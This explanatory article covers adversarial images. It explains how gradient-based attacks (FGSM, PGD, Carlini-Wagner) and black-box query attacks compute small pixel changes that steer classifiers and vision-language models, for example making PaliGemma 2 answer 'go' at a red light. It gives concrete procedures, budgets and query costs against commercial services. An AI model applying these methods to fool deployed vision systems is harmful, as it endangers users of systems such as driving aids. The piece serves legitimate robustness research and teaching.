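# Adversarial images: small calculated pixel changes that control what a vision model outputs

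## What is an adversarial image?

PaliGemma 2 is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and writes text. In an example from NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, engineers gave it a picture of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", and it output "stop". They then kept the question the same and adjusted the picture's pixels in 20 small steps, calculating each step from the model's internals. A person would still call the result a red traffic light, but PaliGemma 2 output "go".

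The second picture is an adversarial image: an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, or an output of that person's choosing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of the field published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a definition that covers other kinds of data too: a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave "at deployment time". The attacker changes only the input, not the model or its training data. Tampering with training data is a different attack, called data poisoning. The change must also be intended to mislead the model, so a photograph that is so dark that a model labels a dog as a cat is hard to classify but not adversarial. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likened adversarial inputs to optical illusions for machines, and researchers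 have since tested that comparison on people.

Researchers call the set of changes to the pixel values a perturbation. A perturbation can be obvious, but it is usually faint, and a person who inspects the picture may find nothing wrong with it. NVIDIA also describes adversarial patches, where the attacker controls one region of the scene, such as a banner advertisement on a screen, and cares less about whether people notice it.

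### What the model receives

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In an ordinary colour picture, each pixel consists of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software commonly rescales them to between 0 and 1, and they are the only information the model receives about the traffic light. A person can't see the difference when one of the numbers changes from 120 to 121, but the change does enter the model's calculations.

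An image classifier, the older and simpler kind of vision model, turns the list into one score for each label in a fixed set. AlexNet, a classifier used in the early experiments, has 1,000 labels. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and a standard formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

A VLM has no such menu. Its usual design, which *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as typical of current models, works in three steps:

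1. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) gives the count: the height divided by the patch size, times the width divided by the patch size. With patches 14 pixels across, a 224 by 224 picture yields 16 × 16 = 256 vectors.
2. A projection, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
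3. The language model takes the image vectors and the text vectors as one sequence and runs them through the same layers. It then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes as one unit. Software picks a token from those scores, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The overall plan is the same from model to model, but the details vary. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of VLMs whose largest member has 235 billion parameters, describes a projection that merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. It also describes extra connections that carry vectors from several encoder layers into matching layers of the language model.

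This design never turns the picture into a written description that somebody could check before the language model uses it. The image passes through as numbers that can vary smoothly, so a slight change in a pixel produces a slight change in the scores of the output tokens. Vassilev and colleagues point to this smoothness as the attacker's advantage with images, since methods based on slopes apply to them directly. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

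### Loss, gradient and access

To calculate a perturbation, the attacker first needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a stated target. In the traffic-light example, the loss was the score of "stop" minus the score of "go", so a lower loss meant the picture was closer to producing "go". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, a loss of about 1.3. By the eighth step, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after the twentieth it led by 13.7 to 5.6, a loss of about −8.1. Between the fourth step and the last, the loss fell mostly because the score of "stop" fell; the score of "go" rose by less than two points.

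The attacker uses the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope measures how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure developers already use to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass, whereas finding them by trial would mean running the model once for each of the 150,528 values. In training, developers use slopes to adjust the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

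*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the simplest way to use the list. The slope at each pixel determines whether to brighten or darken that pixel, and the method then changes all the pixels at once.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Against a classifier with 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers, but a targeted attack needs one specific answer. A VLM offers many more possible targets. NVIDIA treats it as a classifier with one class for each token. When the target was changed from "go" to "eject", the same procedure made PaliGemma 2 answer the traffic-light question with "eject". The developer of a driving system that expects "stop" or "go" may not have planned for any other answer. The target can also be longer than one word, which is how an image can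 act like an instruction.

All of this requires the attacker to compute gradients, which takes the model's weights. An attacker who can read the weights has white-box access, though Vassilev and colleagues define the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model such as PaliGemma 2. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as an ordinary customer of an online service does. Intermediate cases are called gray-box.

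How much a black-box attacker can learn depends on what the service returns. In an example from OpenAI, a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts those percentages, and the attacker can use the shifts to work out the slope. If the service returns only the word "airplane", the attacker learns nothing from the same change. Hiding the percentages gives only limited protection, because pictures that would fool the model still exist, and the attacker can look for them on a substitute model and then try them on the real one. When an image made with one model also fools another, this is called transfer.

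Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. A white-box result such as the traffic light shows what someone with the weights can do, but by itself it is weak evidence about a commercial product whose weights are secret.

### How small is a small change?

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could simply replace the red light with a picture of a green one. So researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and count an attack as successful only if it stays within that budget. Two ways of measuring the total change are common.

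The L∞ measure (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but can rise only to 255, the maximum. Every value in the image may change by the full amount at the same time.

The L2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L2 and L∞ can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L∞ change of about 0.03 and an L2 change of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1, which makes a bright dot, gives 1 on both measures. An L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change everywhere but not the dot, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse.

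Budgets can be much smaller than 8/255. In the best-known adversarial image, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, a kind of ape. Its confidence went from 57.7% for "panda" to 99.3% for "gibbon". The budget was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) instead describes the change as too small to save in a standard 8-bit image file. Either way, the change was invisible to people, and the example is better evidence about the classifier than about what an attacker could send as an ordinary picture.

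A tiny budget is reasonable because a classifier should not respond to a difference that a camera or file format would discard. Larger budgets rest on the looser assumption that people will not notice a numerically small change, which is not guaranteed. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, on images of handwritten digits. They defended it by saying that people can read the altered digits without difficulty, which does not mean that people see no change.

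*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that measures based on pixel values don't always match how people see a change. A slight rotation of a photograph is barely visible, but it counts as a large change because it alters a great many pixel values. A perturbation that counts as small can sometimes markedly alter what people see. The measures also treat all pixels alike, whereas people attend more to some, such as those that form edges.

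Experiments with people support this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared human judgements of small image changes with the whole family of measures that includes L∞ and L2. None of them matched the human judgements, and neither did several alternatives, including one based on a neural network's internal representation. The paper also examined why 27 earlier papers had used these measures. Half used them because other papers had, and none gave evidence that they match human perception.

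*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a better result for one alternative, a distance based on the internal responses of AlexNet. In tests where people viewed images from several kinds of attack, each at three strengths, this distance tracked visibility well. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a network can substitute for human judgments of visibility, but they tested different sets of changes, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Neither study gives any reason to treat 8/255 as a threshold of visibility. Researchers use it as a convention so that they can compare attacks on equal terms.

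### The discovery

The general idea is older than modern image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. They credit Battista Biggio's group and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues with independently finding, in 2013, that gradients are an effective way to construct such inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that the problem affected the deep networks then transforming image recognition.

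Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They could only approximate the smallest change, but for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one well-known figure, AlexNet labels a series of randomly chosen pictures correctly but labels every altered version an ostrich. The typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

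Random noise has a much weaker effect. The group added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

The researchers had expected each perturbation to be an accident of one network's training, but many of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design. The share that did ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. The strictest test used two networks that shared no training images. There the altered digits produced error rates of only 5% to 8%, against a little over 2% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by roughly half, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same enlarged size still caused under 3%. Perturbations therefore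 transferred between networks from the beginning, but unevenly, which summaries of the paper tend to leave out.

Researchers later found the same weakness in models that do tasks other than labelling pictures. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists systems that locate and track objects, as well as models for language and speech. The original search for adversarial images took too much computation to produce as many as training on them would require. A calculation published a year later took much less and made them easy to produce.

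## How are the pixel changes calculated?

An attack uses the same calculation as training, but it changes the picture x instead of the weights θ in the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the label. The attacker often needs to succeed with only one picture, while the developer has to find weights that suit a whole collection. But the attacker has to keep every pixel close to its original value, a limit that doesn't apply to the weights in training.

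In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues dealt with that limit by adding the size of the change to the loss and minimising the total, c·‖x′ − x‖² + L. They had to repeat the minimisation for several values of c to find the smallest change that worked. Goodfellow and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one backward pass.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker will accept any wrong label. The loss then measures how far the output is from the correct label, and the attacker wants to raise it. Write g for the gradient at the original picture and δ for the perturbation. Over a short enough distance the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

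L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, and no single δᵢ may exceed ε in either direction. Each δᵢ appears in only one term and has its own separate limit, so the attacker can settle the pixel values one at a time. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε·|gᵢ|, which gives

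δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It moves a pixel value with an almost flat slope just as far as the one with the steepest, because an L∞ budget limits only the largest change, and moving the other values equally far uses no more of it. Under an L2 budget, every change counts toward the limit, so the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient itself.

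A targeted attack subtracts the pixel change instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the untargeted version as x + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version as x − ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants. The first increases the loss for the correct label, while the second reduces the loss for the attacker's chosen label.

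A model with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let it multiply each input by a weight, add up the results to get a score, and convert the score s into a probability of "go" with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the probability is under one half, it outputs "stop". The weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6), so the score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.1, the probability of "go" is 0.475, and the output is "stop". The slope of the score for each input is simply that input's weight. With ε = 0.1, the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others:

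| Weight | Original input | Change | New input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| −2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

The score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (0.1 × 8 = 0.8) and ends at 0.7. This raises the probability of "go" to 0.668, so the output changes to "go". Moving away from "stop" is the same as moving towards "go" in this example because there are only two labels, but they are different in a model with 1,000 labels.

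No other change within the budget could have raised this score further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their method is exact for models of this type, known as logistic regression. When they tested it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. For a deep network the straight line is only an approximation, but the method still worked well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network mislabelled 87% of the altered pictures at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

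One such step produced the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula raises the loss for the image's correct label, so it pushes the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" or any other label.

Making a model output a chosen label is much harder than making it output any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, tested the single step on Inception v3, a classifier with 1,000 labels, and let ε grow as large as necessary. The step always produced some wrong label, with an average change of only 0.004, or about 1/255 of a pixel's range. It produced the target label 2% of the time when the target was picked at random, and never when the target was the hardest label to reach.

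### Projected gradient descent

The single step fails because the loss is curved. The gradient describes the slopes at the original picture, and those slopes may be different once the pixel values have moved by the full budget.

The fast gradient sign method can fail to raise the loss at all, as a made-up example with two pixel values shows. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, each limited to 0.1, and suppose the loss rises by a + 3b − 40ab. At the original picture the slopes are 1 and 3, both positive, so the method raises both values by 0.1, with an expected gain of 0.4. The actual gain is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.

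If the attacker now moves in steps of 0.02 and recalculates the slopes each time, both changes are at 0.04 after two steps. The slope for a is then negative (1 − 40 × 0.04 = −0.6), so the attacker starts to lower the first value while still raising the second. After nine steps the changes are −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss has risen by 0.6.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this procedure applied to every pixel value at once:

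1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, or against it for a targeted attack.
4. Clip to the budget: if a value now lies more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Clip to valid pixel values, so that nothing falls below 0 or rises above 255.
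6. Go back to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the model gives the wanted output.
7. Round every value to a whole number and check that the picture still works.

Clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Four upward steps bring the value to 128. A fifth would make it 130, so the attacker clips it back to 128. If the slope reverses in the next round, the value goes down to 126. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8 when they trained a network on pictures altered this way. Seven steps are enough for a value to reach the edge of the budget and come most of the way back.

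*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had already described this loop as the "basic iterative method", which starts from the original picture and changes each pixel value by 1 per step. On Carlini and Wagner's test with random target labels, repeated small steps of this kind, with the gradient recalculated each time, succeeded 99% of the time, against 2% for a single step.

Pixel values are fractions during the calculation, but saving the picture rounds them to whole numbers, which can erase a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner complained that earlier work had largely ignored this. Rounding hardly matters at a budget of 10% of the range, but their own changes were so small that it sometimes made the attack fail. When it did, they adjusted individual pixel values until the attack worked again, which always succeeded. In the most extreme case, they made Inception v3 output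 a wrong label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, so that perturbation, unlike the panda's, certainly fits into an ordinary image file.

### What random starts add

In the two-pixel example, a run that starts at a = 0.08 and b = −0.06 ends at a different peak, a = +0.1 and b = −0.1, with a gain of only 0.2. It stops there because every small move from that corner lowers the loss or exceeds the budget. The original picture was the better starting point in this case, but the attacker can't know that in advance, so it helps to run PGD several times from random points within the budget and keep the best result.

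How much this helps depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

They also measured accuracy under attack on networks trained to resist adversarial images. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% after a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. The network trained on handwritten digits was far more resistant. Its accuracy was 91.8% after 100 steps from one random start, and taking the most effective of 20 starts lowered it modestly, to 89.3%.

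In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues later used an L2 budget to attack the same kind of digit network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes. With a budget of 2.0, PGD from one start left the accuracy at 79.6%, and 100 starts lowered it only to 59.8%, but a method that uses no gradients lowered it to 16.7%. The network's gradients gave little indication of where the adversarial images were, a condition that researchers call gradient masking. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it does make a failed PGD run weak evidence that a picture has no adversarial version, even with many restarts. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

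PGD is still commonly used. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) names it as a way to find a picture that steers a VLM towards a chosen response. The loss then covers a sequence of tokens instead of one label. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked four openly published VLMs using only their image encoders, and started each search from a slightly noisy copy of the original picture.

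### The Carlini–Wagner attack

With PGD, the attacker sets the size of the change and sees how far the loss moves, whereas Carlini and Wagner fixed the result and looked for the smallest change that achieves it. In the four-input example, the score has to rise by 0.1 to reach the dividing line, and each unit of ε raises it by 8. Any ε above 0.0125 is enough, so the perturbation of 0.1 was eight times as large as necessary.

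For a deep network nobody can read off the answer like this, so Carlini and Wagner minimised a sum:

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, a difference between two scores like the traffic-light loss. It is set to zero once the target has the highest score. The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change small. The search barely changes the original picture if c is too low, and it moves quickly to the target without limiting the size of the change if c is too high. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c under 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but became less efficient. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the search with different values and kept the smallest c that worked.

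This is close to the formula that Szegedy and colleagues used, and the main improvement is in f. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is nearly flat around a picture that the network labels with confidence and steep only near the adversarial image. Carlini and Wagner measured average slopes of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial image, a ratio of roughly 500,000. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large for the rest of it. The raw scores change much more evenly along the path, so one value of c can work throughout. Of the seven functions Carlini and Wagner tried for f, the best gave changes about a third as large as the worst.

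They also avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer can set the search to continue until the target label leads by a chosen margin.

On Inception v3 with random targets, the L∞ version succeeded every time with an average change of 0.006, about a step and a half out of 255. The repeated gradient-sign method needed 0.01. This small improvement took much more computation. The attack typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones (about 10 times slower than the repeated sign method), though it took no more than a few minutes per picture. The L2 version made a larger improvement, with changes between a tenth and a half the size of those of the best previously published attack.

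The attack therefore suits someone who wants to find the smallest change that will fool a model. It also helps when the ordinary loss gives no usable slope. Carlini and Wagner built it to test a defence that made the loss so flat that the computer often rounded its slopes to zero. Their attack used the model's raw scores instead and still succeeded on every picture. PGD is more practical when the budget is fixed in advance or someone needs a large number of adversarial images.

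### Estimating the gradient from outputs

All these calculations except the gradient-free search need the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can still estimate a slope by trial. In the four-input example, raising the third input by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so its slope is 3. *Prior Convictions* (2018) explains that an attacker can repeat this for every input and then run PGD, but the number of queries grows with the number of inputs.

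*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient with two queries per pixel value, one slightly above the current value and one slightly below. An input image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. *ZOO* avoids most of these queries by updating a few pixel values at a time, starting with those that seem to matter most.

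Another method needs fewer queries because it changes all the pixel values together. The attacker adds a pattern of random noise to the picture and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and queries again. If the target's score is higher with the noise added than with it subtracted, the pattern points at least partly in a direction that raises the score. The attacker weights each pattern by the difference it made and averages the results to approximate the gradient. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes one attack that uses a single pair of queries per step, however many pixel values the picture has. The estimate is rough, but the sign steps in PGD use only the sign of each slope. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that estimates only these signs.

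In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) combined noise patterns with PGD and measured how many queries the attack needed on Inception v3. They used a budget of 0.05, a random target for each picture, and three levels of access. The last column shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price they quote from a commercial image-checking service, ignoring the service's free allowance.

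| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

When only the top label is visible, the attacker can't start from the original picture, because the output doesn't include the target's score. Ilyas and colleagues instead started with a picture of the target and gradually blended in the original while keeping the target as the top label. When the model gave no probabilities at all, they queried many noisy copies of the current picture and used the share still labeled as the target in place of the missing score. Each estimate takes a batch of queries, which is why the attack needs millions of them.

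*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs fewer queries than earlier attacks that see only the model's output label. It uses a picture on the boundary between two labels, where a slight change can switch the output from one to the other. The attack makes a series of slight changes to this picture and checks which label each one produces. Together, the results indicate the direction of the gradient.

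Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision as it stood in December 2017, when the commercial service returned scores for only some of its labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the attack took about 20,000 queries for one picture, with pixel changes limited to 25.5/255, around three times the common limit of 8/255.

An attacker who will settle for any wrong label needs far fewer queries. In the gradient-free method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attacker covers the picture with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square and shifts its colours to the limit of the budget, keeping the shift only if it helps. The squares shrink as the search goes on. At a budget of 0.05, nearly every attack on three classifiers succeeded, and the successful ones took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries. On the weakest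 classifier the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

Attackers need the fewest queries when they calculate the pictures on other models and query the target mainly to check and adjust them. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 downloadable classifiers to attack Google Cloud Vision. With a budget of 12/255, it changed the top label on 91% of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries each. Any different label counted as a success, so the result isn't comparable with the 20,000 queries for a chosen label. For models that handle text as well as images, Liu (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, criticises existing black-box attacks for using too many queries. If a service running such a model returned only a written answer, the attacker would also lack the probabilities used in the estimates that need fewer queries.

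## Why do such small changes alter what a model outputs?

The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel value, but it doesn't explain why moving each value a few steps out of 255 is enough to change the output. An early guess was that deep networks are extremely irregular, with small pockets of error scattered among the correct answers, and that ordinary test pictures almost never land in those pockets. Researchers have since developed four other explanations, which attribute the weakness to simple addition, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, or the way networks store information. None is generally accepted.

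### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the opposite of irregularity. They argued that networks are too close to linear models such as the four-input example, where the attack raised the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. For n pixel values with weights of average size m, that is

ε × m × n

The budget ε stays the same when pictures get larger, but n grows.

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If the weights average 0.001 in size and ε is 8/255, each pixel value moves the score by only about 0.00003. Together they move it by 0.001 × 150,528 × 8/255, or about 4.7, which is enough to take the score from −2.35 to +2.35. In the stop-or-go formula from the four-input example, this raises the probability of "go" from 9% to 91%.

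Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the total shift typically grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388. If every weight has a size of 0.001, the typical shift is 0.001 × 388 × 8/255, or about 0.012. This fits the early finding that networks tolerate far more random noise than adversarial change.

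Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast when they added noise during training. An ordinarily trained network mislabelled 89.4% of their altered handwritten digits. Training on digits with random noise, limited to the same maximum change per pixel, hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random noise rarely lines up with the weights, so it gives the network almost no training on the changes that cause these errors.

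Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. One common part, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The formula leaves out how far ordinary pictures lie from the dividing line between two labels. Suppose a linear model has 150,528 weights of exactly +0.001 and has to tell bright pictures, with an average pixel value of 0.7, from dark ones, with an average of 0.3. If the dividing line is at 0.5, a bright picture scores about 30 above it and a dark one about 30 below. An attacker can still shift the score by 4.7, but that is too little to change the label. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin made this objection in general form, showing that linear models can be built that are not sensitive to adversarial images. *Verifying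 the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable to them. Many small effects can therefore add up to a different label only when pictures with different labels lie close together in the direction of the attack.

Other evidence contradicts the claim that deep networks are nearly linear between a picture and its adversarial version. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every point where a straight path between two pictures crosses from one piece to another. If the linear explanation is right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They didn't, and paths towards adversarial images crossed more pieces than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the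 linear explanation. That seems right if the assumption is taken literally, although the loss can keep rising along most of a path that crosses many pieces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

A second group of explanations makes no assumption about how the model works. The best-known example is *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in which a classifier must tell which of two spheres with the same centre an artificial data point lies on. One sphere has a radius of 1 and the other 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019).

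Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem sets an upper limit, for any classifier, on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. The average reaches this limit when the errors form a single round cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, the limit is about 1.2. In 150,528 dimensions it is about 0.006, even though two random points on the sphere are still about 1.4 apart.

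The distance shrinks because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so nearly every point outside the cap is close to its edge. Gilmer and colleagues trained three networks on the spheres, estimated their error rates from a million random points, and searched for nearby errors with PGD. They judged the networks' boundaries well behaved given how many errors the networks made. On this view, adversarial images are an ordinary result of a model making some errors, and the only remedy is for it to make far fewer.

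*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, gives a theorem that doesn't assume the model already mislabels some pictures. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes it, the probability that a picture either is already mislabelled or has an adversarial version within a fixed L2 distance approaches 1 as the number of pixel values grows. The theorem mainly assumes that the density of each class has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of pixel values, so the pictures can't crowd into a tiny part of the space. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises related theorems, which assume that points are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube.

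Natural images probably don't meet these assumptions. A picture with random pixel values looks like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Photographs therefore fill only a thin, structured part of the space of possible pictures. Their density there is enormous, so a theorem that depends on a bound for that density guarantees very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, judges the sphere result unlikely to explain practical adversarial images by itself.

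Even for the two spheres, high dimension doesn't rule out a robust classifier. A rule that classifies points by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to construct a robust classifier for the spheres from the data, but reports that it is extremely hard to train standard networks to be robust on them when the dimension is large. So the difficulty in that case is finding a robust rule. Ilyas and colleagues similarly point out that developers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets of real pictures, so the geometry can't make all of the observed weakness unavoidable.

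*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers all the copies of a single picture that random noise could produce. These copies have a known distribution, so the geometric theorem applies to them exactly, without any assumption about how photographs are distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value and the network mislabels 1% of the copies, there must be a mislabeled image within an L2 distance of 0.233 of the original. A typical noisy copy is about 39 away. Spread evenly, a change of 0.233 shifts each pixel value by less than a fifth of one step on the 255-step scale.

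In two of the paper's examples, a flat boundary would put errors at distances of 0.081 and 0.246. An attack found them at 0.159 and 0.189, so the prediction is rough but of the right order of magnitude. The paper also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against small perturbations mainly because it lowered the error rate in noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept the connection between adversarial errors and errors in noise, but object that it doesn't explain the errors in noise.

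A newer explanation is also based on high dimension, but in the network rather than in the pictures. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial images to the high dimensionality of the set of all inputs that a network classifies as a given concept. It proposes lowering this dimensionality to remove adversarial images, so training could in principle solve the problem.

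### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial images to something the network has learned correctly. In their theory, a feature is any number f(x) calculated from a picture x. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every picture, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one.

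Training a network for accuracy doesn't favour patterns that people notice over patterns they don't. A person may recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but any pattern that reliably accompanies the label "cat" lowers the training loss just as well, including one too faint for people to see.

To test whether such patterns exist, they ran an experiment in which nearly every training label looked wrong:

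1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with correct labels.
2. They assigned each photograph a new label and used PGD to perturb it until the classifier output that label. The changes were hard for a person to see.
3. They saved the photograph under the new label, so that a picture of a dog might now be a "cat".
4. They trained a new network only on these pictures.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

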